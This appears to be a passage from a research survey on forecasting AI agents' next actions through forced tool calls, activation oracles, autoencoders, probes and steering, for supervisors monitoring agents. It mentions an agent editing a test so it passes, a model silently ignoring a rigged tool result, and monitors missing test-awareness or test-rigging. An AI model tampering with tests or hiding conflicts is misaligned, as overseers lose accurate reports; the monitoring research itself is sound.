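which is always below 2. With $G$ and $T$ at 2 seconds, $g$ at 0.3 seconds and only 40% of predictions right, the agent still runs 1.2 times as fast. A predictor can therefore be worth running even if it is usually wrong, but a supervisor who relied on it would be misled more often than not.

Speed research carefully records whether predictions were right, because a stored result is useful only if it came from the right call. But these records include few actions that change something, such as editing a file, the kind of action a supervisor would most want to foresee. A wrong guess has to be harmless, so *SPORK* runs predicted calls only for tools that read information, such as web search.

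### The method, step by step

*SPORK* gets its predictions from the running agent itself, without any training:

1. Start the agent's turn as usual and wait for its first token.
2. Send a second request with the same text, followed by the opening of a tool call. The model can then only continue with a tool's name and arguments. The server has already processed the shared text, so this branch takes about 0.35 seconds instead of 1.6.
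3. Read the call that the branch writes, along with the probability of each token. The confidence score is the lowest probability among the tokens of the tool's name.
4. If the confidence is at least 0.90, run the tool. Otherwise, wait for more reasoning and branch again from the longer prefix.
5. When the original agent writes its call, compare the two. Use the stored result only if the name and every argument are identical.

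The original agent never sees the branch's prediction, so a wrong guess does not influence its reasoning.

### Tool names come early and arguments come late

*SPORK* tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, by branching at or near the start of its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Tools available | Tool name matched |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia search | 99.6% |
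| BFCL | A set for each request | 99.2% |
| GAIA | Two, for searching and reading the web | 98.3% |
| BrowseComp | Two, for searching and reading the web | 83.7% |
| τ²-bench | 30, across two kinds of customer service | 74.6% |

The HotpotQA figure is not evidence of foresight, because every call there uses the same tool. The 74.6% on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, is more informative, but interpreting it requires a comparison with always guessing the most common tool.

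Predicting the exact arguments was harder, with accuracy from 7.6% to 83.9% across the five benchmarks. To find out when the arguments become final, the researchers forced a call at six points in the complete reasoning traces for 118 GAIA questions. The arguments exactly matched those of the actual call 7.6% of the time at the start, 61.0% after 80% of the trace and 97.5% at its end. More than a third of the calls therefore reached their final wording in the last fifth of the reasoning. By then, the query may already be written in the trace, where a text monitor could read it without forcing a call.

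In the paper's opening example, a branch made after the first token produces the exact web query that the agent writes about 2,000 tokens later. But on GAIA, where the agent also searches the web, only about one early prediction in 13 matched exactly. The averages suggest that the model often chooses a tool early but decides much later what input to give it.

On GAIA, even wrong predictions shared a median of 18 opening tokens with the eventual call. This overlap saves computing time, but it is weak evidence that the model had already determined part of its query, because calls to the same tool share the tool's name, the argument's label and the surrounding punctuation.

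The confidence score helps to identify wrong tool names. On GAIA, the name's mean probability was 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. But the score covers only the name, so it can't be used to detect a wrong query when the model is confident that it should call a search tool. The score also didn't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones on τ²-bench when the model ran without reasoning, as both averaged about 0.979.

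The researchers chose the 0.90 threshold using 997 predictions on GAIA. The threshold accepted every prediction with the right name, and 88% of those it accepted were right. It rejected 77% of the predictions, which implies that only about a fifth of the 997 had the right name, far fewer than the 98.3% in the table. The system branches again after an unconfident prediction, so the 997 probably include many repeated attempts at difficult turns. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which prefixes the researchers count.

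How often an early guess matches the agent's eventual choice also depends on how far the agent has got with its task. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, had search agents propose actions without reasoning and compared these with the actions they chose after reasoning. The two matched 73.4% of the time at the first step, about 40% of the time overall, and as little as 11% in later steps. In early steps, the agent mostly searches for names and keywords from the question, while in later ones it has to combine what it has found.

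The type of action matters too. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that either search the web or open a page from the results. The agents wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as much reasoning before a search as before opening a page. Two large models each answered six fewer of 103 GAIA questions correctly when they had to write their searches without reasoning. When they opened pages without reasoning, one model answered one more question correctly and the other answered one fewer. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a call made without reasoning is a better guide to which page an agent will open than to what it will search for.

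### Whether an agent predicts itself better than others do

*Speculate While You Reason* compares an agent's predictions of its own calls with those of smaller models from the same family. It replaces all the reasoning in the current turn with a short stock thought that the user has provided what the agent needs and that a tool call comes next. The agent's prediction is the call it would make without thinking about this step, after being told that a call is due.

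On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, Qwen3-4B predicted its exact next call 25.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.3% for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. *SPORK* found a similar gap between Qwen3-32B and a 4-billion-parameter relative. The larger model's predictions exactly matched its own arguments 29.6% of the time on HotpotQA and 10.9% on GAIA, compared with 16.1% and 5.6% for the smaller one.

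The agent may have an advantage because the same weights produce both the prediction and the call, or because the other predictors are weaker models, which might be worse at working out what a sensible agent would do next. A fairer test would give the same prefix to an unrelated model of equal ability. On easy tasks, even a much smaller model can predict another agent's calls well. Nichols and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model trained for tool calling to predict the calls of a 120-billion-parameter agent on BFCL, and it was right about 80% of the time. The request probably determines most of those calls, so a model can match them without access to the agent's plans.

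*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows how much such controls can matter, although it tested a different kind of self-prediction. Twelve models were asked how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their measured behaviour. When the same models were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. Using the other models' average measured behaviour as the prediction, without asking the model anything, gave 0.53.

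A forced call makes the model act instead of describing how it would act, so it may work even where self-description fails.

### Training a model to predict itself

*Speculate While You Reason* also trains the agent to make these predictions. The agent first learns from examples of successful runs and the calls they contain. Reinforcement learning then alternates between four updates that reward solving tasks and eight that reward predicting the agent's next call. Both kinds of update change the same weights, and the calls the agent learns to predict come from its latest runs.

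| Exact next call predicted, average of five benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| After learning from examples | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 66.3% |

Task success stayed about the same, rising from 26.4% to 27.7% for Qwen3-4B.

The scores may have risen because the model got better at predicting its calls, or because its calls became easier to predict. Both tasks use the same weights, so practice at writing calls without reasoning could make the agent's reasoned calls more like its unreasoned ones. The published comparisons don't distinguish between these explanations, because the smaller models predicted only the untrained agent's calls. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted 18.6% of Qwen3-4B's calls. If it did much better on the trained agent, that would show that the agent had become more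 predictable.

The training seems to have changed the agent's behaviour. After training on search tasks, Qwen3-4B correctly predicted 45.6% of its tool calls on airline customer service tasks, up from 35.6%, but its success rate on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 17.6%.

Other studies also suggest that training a model to predict itself can change the behaviour or internal states that the predictions are meant to measure. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), networks that learned to predict their own internal states became simpler.

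*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of itself match its behaviour, by adjusting either the descriptions or the behaviour. Training the descriptions, which is meant to leave the behaviour unchanged, raised an outside model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

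Self-prediction can still be accurate after training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of how earlier versions of them had behaved. The models' own explanations often fitted their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour described in the training data. This worked when the training explanations were still correlated enough with the models' current behaviour.

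A trained readout may therefore be accurate without being independent of the agent's behaviour. It can help someone supervising the trained agent if they test it on that agent, but it is much weaker evidence of how early the original agent settled on its calls.

### When two calls count as the same

Exact matching is a sensible rule for reusing a tool's result, but it underestimates how often two calls mean the same thing because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, it rejects equivalent search queries with different wording. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) measured a similar effect in reasoning steps. Two models each wrote the next step from the same prefix, and an automatic test judged 45.8% of 20,496 pairs to have the same meaning. Of those, 56.5% differed in at least one token. If GAIA queries behaved similarly, the 7.6% exact match rate at the start would correspond to about 17% agreement in meaning.

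The matching rule may also explain why search queries seemed to settle much earlier in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, which compared them by text similarity. That study also used a different model and different tasks, so the rule may not account for the whole difference from *SPORK*.

Word overlap can also make two different queries look alike. The queries "population of Perth in 2020" and "population of Perth in 2021" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8 on the word-overlap measure that *Speculate While You Reason* uses as a training reward, even when the search depends on the year.

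A language model can act as the judge instead. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), the judge must decide whether two calls use the same tool, have equivalent argument values, and would give the user the same result. For example, "NYC" and "New York" count as equivalent.

Another option is to run both calls and compare the results. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) does this for database queries and, when the results differ, measures how many of the intended rows a query returns. Two queries can mean different things and still return the same rows from one database. For example, "orders over $100" and "orders over $90" return the same rows if no order falls between those amounts. *SpecHop* (2026) treats two tool results as equivalent if they lead the agent to the same next state.

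These rules can disagree about the failing-test agent. Suppose an early forced call patches the parser, but the agent later edits the test.

| Rule | Same call? |
|---|---|
| Same tool name | Yes, if both use the file-editing tool |
| Exact match | No |
| Same test result | Yes, because the test passes either way |
| Same files changed | No |

Exact matching treats the two edits as different, but it would also treat two parser patches as different if they differed only in a variable's name. For this supervisor, comparing which files the calls change is more useful than comparing their exact text or test results.

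### Forcing a call when none is coming

A forced tool call can predict an agent's next step only if the agent was going to call a tool. *SPORK* examined 11 turns on τ²-bench where the agent had called no tool, and judged that the agent should have made 9 of the forced calls. The paper treats this as a way to correct an overcautious model, but all 11 calls were wrong as predictions of what the agent would do.

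A common error is predicting a tool call when the agent goes on to make none. Mitra and colleagues ran *SPORK*'s method on 155 customer-service tasks and recorded what the agent did after each of 802 predicted calls. It made the predicted call 61.3% of the time, a different call 21.6% of the time, and no call 17.1% of the time. The cases with no call made up 44% of the wrong predictions.

The confidence score does little to filter out predicted calls when the model isn't going to call a tool, because it measures which tool the model would choose if it had to choose one. The threshold for running a predicted call let through 93.4% of cases where a call followed, but also 87.4% of cases where none did. Mitra and colleagues' alternative leaves the model free to start a message instead. At its own threshold, it let through 82.3% of cases with a call and 28.5% of those without.

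In one example, a customer wants to exchange a bookshelf for a camera, but the order has not arrived yet. The agent eventually explains this in a message. When forced to make a tool call at five points in its reasoning, it chose each time to transfer the customer to a human, with the same 54-word summary, so the prediction was stable but wrong. When the model was free to start a message instead, the probability of a tool call was 0.000 at all five points.

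*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports that an agent's instructions already incline it toward calling tools. Forcing it to begin a call also removes its chance to decline. In the failing-test example, an agent that was about to ask the user which behaviour is intended might instead write a call that edits the test. A supervisor would then see evidence of tampering that the agent was not going to attempt.

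The format of the call can also change what the method measures. *SPORK* tested the method on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B using the model's native XML format. The software could read 97% of the forced calls, but only 4.5% named the right tool. The model tended to name the tool for its final goal instead of the one for its next step. The researchers switched to JSON for their main tests. Because a well-formed call can still name the wrong tool, each combination of model and format should be checked against the calls the agent actually makes.

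### How forced calls compare with forced answers

Forcing an agent to state its next tool call early reveals only one of many possible calls, whereas a forced answer to a multiple-choice question comes with a probability for every option. The confidence score for the call may cover only the tool's name. Seeing the alternatives requires repeated sampling. In Nichols and colleagues' experiments, nine samples from a 1-billion-parameter predictor included the right call nearly 60% more often than one sample did.

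Repeating the measurement along the trace helps identify calls that have settled. Mitra and colleagues treat a call as settled if the agent gives it at three checks in a row, the probability of making any call is at least 0.9, and the prediction matches the call already running. When they applied this rule to recorded runs, the prediction matched the eventual call 91.7% of the time on τ²-bench, 93.8% on HotpotQA and 97.6% on BFCL. Repeated answers were much less reliable in mathematics. This may be because many tool calls reuse order numbers and other details already in the conversation, whereas a mathematical answer often depends on calculations the model has yet to do.

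Mitra and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once a call had settled and its tool had finished running, then let the agent write its own action. On τ²-bench, the agent took 52.7% of the actions in the benchmark's answer key, compared with 50.7% for a version of *SPORK* that did not stop the reasoning. The difference was within the experiment's noise, so the remaining reasoning seems to have added little at those points. The system stopped the reasoning on 589 of 871 turns. The other turns averaged 854 tokens of reasoning, compared with 708 across all turns in the *SPORK* run, so early predictions were least available where the agent reasoned longest.

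## Free-text descriptions of a model's activations

Two newer methods take activations from a prefix and return ordinary sentences. Unlike a probe, they don't need a list of labels, so they could in principle report a plan that nobody thought to list. They also don't require the agent to be about to call a tool, which a forced tool call does. In both methods, a second language model writes the sentences and may write something plausible that isn't in the activations.

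### Asking questions about injected activations

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activations at one layer, for one token or several.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question.
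3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

4. Let the oracle write its answer. It has the activations but not the text they came from.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about the instructions an assistant is following, such as what tone it should take. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations, and these examples need no labelling. Training takes 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

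One of the main tests uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Most of an oracle's questions need answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove this requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error,

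$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2 .$$

The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Training has two stages:

1. Cut ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would need to track in order to predict the next words. Train the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to recover the activation from them. This explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
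2. Have the verbalizer write new descriptions. Reward it when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. This raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable or true. Without the first stage, the text in some runs became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Even with it, the rate of false claims about the source text stayed roughly flat during the second stage, and the writing got worse. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true.

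The method also takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace requires generating about five million tokens.

### Plans and answers that appear early

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model's second line ended in "rabbit".

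A reader could have guessed that rhyme from the carrot, so the description alone proves little. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

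In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this. Forcing a tool call could have correctly predicted the call the model would make without revealing that it would ignore the result.

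Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model started writing in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

Descriptions can also make a model seem less decided than it is. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, so its eventual-outcome distribution was close to certain. Yet the descriptions presented it as still weighing odd and even responses.

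### Recovering the text and guessing from it

A correct description may come from text inversion, in which the describing model reconstructs the text around an activation and infers the answer from that text. In the failing-test example, an oracle might recover that the agent has just opened the parser file, then predict that it will patch the parser. Even if the prediction is right, a text monitor could make it without activations.

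Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that oracles are especially prone to this, because the task in about 600,000 of their million training examples is to produce nearby words. As with probes, a text-only baseline can test for it. Here the baseline is a language model that answers the same question from the text.

Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points where a reasoning model was about to backtrack or change its approach, and asked the oracle what the model was unsure about. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the ones a language model could infer from the preceding text, about 100 remained, less than 5% of all the answers.

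The baseline's strength depends on how much text it receives. A language model given only the few tokens whose activations the oracle had received got none of 181 cases right. It got 51 right when it was also given the user's question. The strictest baseline receives the whole prefix, since activations can carry information from any earlier token.

A stricter test keeps the nearby words the same and changes the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a key fact, and inserted identical neutral phrases into the model's reasoning on both. The oracle's answer about whether the model lacked information was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

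An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and a control for text inversion.

The oracle did somewhat better when it chose from a list. Given four possible reasons for a backtrack, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model reading the same few tokens. But there were only 15 questions, so the gap is three answers.

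### Training on the unseen rest of a trace

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a reasoning trace in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle then received only the first part's activations.

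This trains the oracle to predict what the model is heading toward. But the correct answer comes from a single continuation, so the training rewards the oracle for matching that continuation, even if the model could easily have continued differently.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a benchmark of 11 tests. In one test, the oracle has to predict which answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question if it were forced to answer partway through its reasoning. They adjust the overall score for chance.

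| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with only the new questions added | 0.310 |
| Original, with only the word-prediction text changed to the model's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

The full recipe also supplies activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and adds them at double strength. A score for avoiding false statements first fell, perhaps because more specific answers are easier to get wrong, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

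The original oracle also did better with more input when Bauer and colleagues asked it why a model was about to backtrack. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the activation of one token and 2.10 when it was given those of 50. With 50 tokens, it scored higher than a copy of the model that answered from the full text. This is some evidence that the oracle does more than recover text, although a stronger reader of the text might have done as well.

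Early in the project, however, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task using the full preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

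### How simple probes compare

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, built nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading a reasoning trace. They avoided the single-continuation problem by sampling many continuations. One task is to predict whether a model will soon stop reasoning. A prefix counts as "yes" only if at least 45 of 50 continuations stop between 20 and 60 tokens later, and as "no" only if at least 45 run past 200 tokens or never stop.

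Simple probes did this well, with AUROCs above 0.90 even when trained on other kinds of questions. GPT-5.2, acting as a text monitor, predicted that nearly every trace would end soon. On six of the nine tasks, probes or a word-count classifier beat the text monitors.

The probes were less reliable at estimating the entropy of the model's forced answers. The best one explained 42% of the variance on familiar kinds of question. On new datasets its median score was −0.88, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that differences in scale were the cause, because typical entropy varied widely between datasets.

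They did not test oracles, but Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on these tasks and found that they matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. If someone already knows which question to ask and has labelled examples, a probe therefore works as well and takes fewer resources. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version of the testbed, also tried a language-model agent with interpretability tools, and no method was best on every task.

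Oracles can look worse than they are if one judges them only by the answers they state. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was deferring to the user's opinion, and its AUROC was at most about 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle tended to answer "No" regardless of the truth, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. When they compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No", its AUROC was 0.83.

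### Vague answers, invented details and blind spots

Jakkli and colleagues found that 49.4% of an oracle's answers were vague or generic. For example, its answers often described a model as uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most mathematics problems. Specific answers could be badly wrong. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When asked which number a model was about to give, it repeatedly answered 10 and 12, even when the answer was 138 or −8,369.

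Autoencoders invent details too. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes.

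This advice is of limited use to the supervisor of the failing-test agent. The theme "a coding agent dealing with a failing test" fits all the likely outcomes. The supervisor needs to know whether the agent will change the parser or the test, which is a detail, and these descriptions are more likely to get details wrong.

Descriptions can also leave out something the model has plainly noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, these signs appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about being tested showed no sign of it. The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, but they warn against reading it as a probability.

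Training can create more specific gaps, leaving an oracle worse at recovering the secret of the model it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that each kept a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret.

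A probe could still find the word inside these oracles, but they did not output it. This is possibly because something present in every training example never helps distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. An oracle trained on an agent that constantly rigs its tests might similarly fail to report the rigging, though nobody has tested this.

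### Judging how far to trust a description

One can ask an oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this filter on the secret-word task, with ten samples and a threshold of eight. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. Out of 100 items, the filter would keep about 18 right answers and discard about 28 items that the oracle would have got right without it. Longer descriptions are harder to compare than single words, so they would first need to be grouped by meaning.

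Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared agreement with other measures of confidence on the same kind of task. These included asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number and scoring each of the 20 possible secret words directly. The AUROCs below show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, 20 listed words | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, listed words |
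|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The stated confidence was useless, and one oracle reported 100% almost every time. Agreement worked much better, but giving the oracle a list of the words worked best and also raised accuracy. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle often wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when it could pick the right word from the list. A list can therefore recover information that an oracle has but leaves out of its free-text answer, provided someone can write the list.

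Agreement among descriptions also measures the oracle's consistency, not the probability of an outcome. Even if the oracle predicts in nine out of ten descriptions of an activation that the agent will patch the parser, the agent might still edit the test in a third of its continuations.

### Reading out phrases instead of sentences

Another group of methods returns short phrases. These methods build on the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer on average, and uses that estimate to rank the tokens the activation promotes. Because the J-lens ranks single tokens, it may return only "black" for an activation that represents a black hole.

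*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes two earlier ways to get whole phrases from a model's activations. Template Lens prepares a representation for each phrase on a fixed list. Oracle Lens needs no list but requires training extra models to generate phrases and turn them back into activations.

Their own method, Concept Lens, needs much less preparation. It takes highly ranked tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases, using the original text as context. It then places each phrase in a neutral prompt, records the resulting activations, and ranks the phrases by how well their activations match the one under study. The original text can influence which phrases are generated, but the ranking depends on the match.

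Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea. In one, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so it has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The right phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one of several middle layers for 36.6% of prompts, averaged over five models, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens. Replacing the J-lens with a different token-level lens raised the figure to 54.5%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens, so the main difficulty was proposing the phrase.

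Concept Lens can reveal differences that the model's answer does not. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles about who was youngest, one of them self-contradictory. The model named the same person both times, but Concept Lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

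## Experiments that change the reasoning or the activations

A readout can predict a model's choice without measuring anything that causes it. To find out what causes the choice, researchers change part of the process and check whether the choice changes. They can edit the written reasoning or steer the model by adding a vector to its activations.

### Why accurate decoding does not settle the question

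Suppose two numbers inside a model always rise and fall together, but the model's choice depends on only one of them. A probe that reads the other number will predict the choice perfectly, yet changing that number will have no effect on the choice.

The same can happen with directions in the activations. Let $r\cdot h$ be the score a model gives to some action, where $h$ is the activation vector and $r$ contains the weights that the rest of the model applies to it. Adding $\alpha$ times a probe's direction $w$ changes the score by

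$$r\cdot(h+\alpha w)-r\cdot h=\alpha\,(r\cdot w).$$

If $r$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the change is zero, however well $w\cdot h$ predicts the action. Real models are not this simple, but *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found that, in late layers at the last token, the probe direction for whether a model needed a tool was nearly perpendicular to the probe direction for whether it called one. *ASA* (2026) points out that even when a probe detects the need for a tool almost perfectly, the model still has to write the exact text that opens a call, followed by valid arguments.

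Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a decoded signal to correct Llama-3.1-8B's errors on medical questions. Liu targeted wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its attempts. A probe distinguished these from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question ($r=-0.002$). The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error is unlikely.

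Liu attributes this to the signal being entangled with the computation that solves the problem. About 88% of the direction was shared with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Timing may also matter, because the probe read the last token of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the prompt reached only 54.4% (chance was 50%), so much of the signal may appear only once the model has gone wrong.

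A stronger probe does not necessarily mean more effective steering either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to steer models toward acknowledging hints in their reasoning. Across four kinds of hint, the acknowledgment probe's AUROC showed no relationship to how well steering worked, although four data points per model are too few to rule one out.

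### An agent with four possible moves

Okcu and colleagues edited both the text and the activations of the same agent. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, receives a text map of a 9×9 grid and must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it reasons, typically for about 1,500 tokens, and then moves left, right, up or down. Its input includes the whole map but not its earlier moves.

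The researchers first tracked how each choice formed. They forced a move at up to 80 prefixes of the reasoning per decision, collecting 98,310 readings from 1,276 decisions in 95 runs. On average, the probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. It rose almost as much when they counted only prefixes that ended before the text mentioned any candidate move, so the model was not just repeating what it had written.

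The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. The preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point. Further changes were less likely when confidence was higher, but even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance of at least one more switch.

In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify where the text settled on a move. The forced move settled earlier in nearly all of them, by a median of 523 tokens. This lead depends on a strict definition, under which the text settles only at a concluding sentence that names the eventual move, with no other move mentioned afterwards. Only 37% of all decisions reached their commitment point before the text had mentioned a candidate move, so a text monitor might have had some evidence well before the concluding sentence.

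The "belief-action gap" of the study's title measures how well a move fits the information decoded from the activations. Probes for the agent's position, the key and the door give a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each state $s$ of the grid. A second model, fitted to the agent's moves, gives each state a value $g(s)$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, the gap for the agent's actual move $a_t$ is

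$$R=\max_{a}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\hat q}\,[g(T(s,a))]-\mathbb E_{s\sim\hat q}\,[g(T(s,a_t))].$$

The gap is zero when the agent makes the best move for the decoded state. Across 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 for moves the agent was forced to make before reasoning and 0.268 for moves it made afterward. The probe's accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position in states it was not trained on fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the decoded information without making that information more precise.

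The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the values before and after reasoning come from separately fitted models. The later model predicted the agent's moves better, at 45.2% against 29.2%, and a better fit tends to produce a smaller gap. Some simpler observations don't depend on these values. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of six reported facts about the grid was correct.

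### Changing what the agent has written

To test whether the written reasoning affects the move, Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. They did this 396 times, keeping about 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning. When they forced a move, the move belonging to the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move belonging to the map. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

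Adding a single sentence was often enough to change the model's move. At 240 prefixes, the researchers added a remark that the model should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice, then immediately forced a move. The results below cover the 201 cases where that second choice differed from the move the agent had eventually made.

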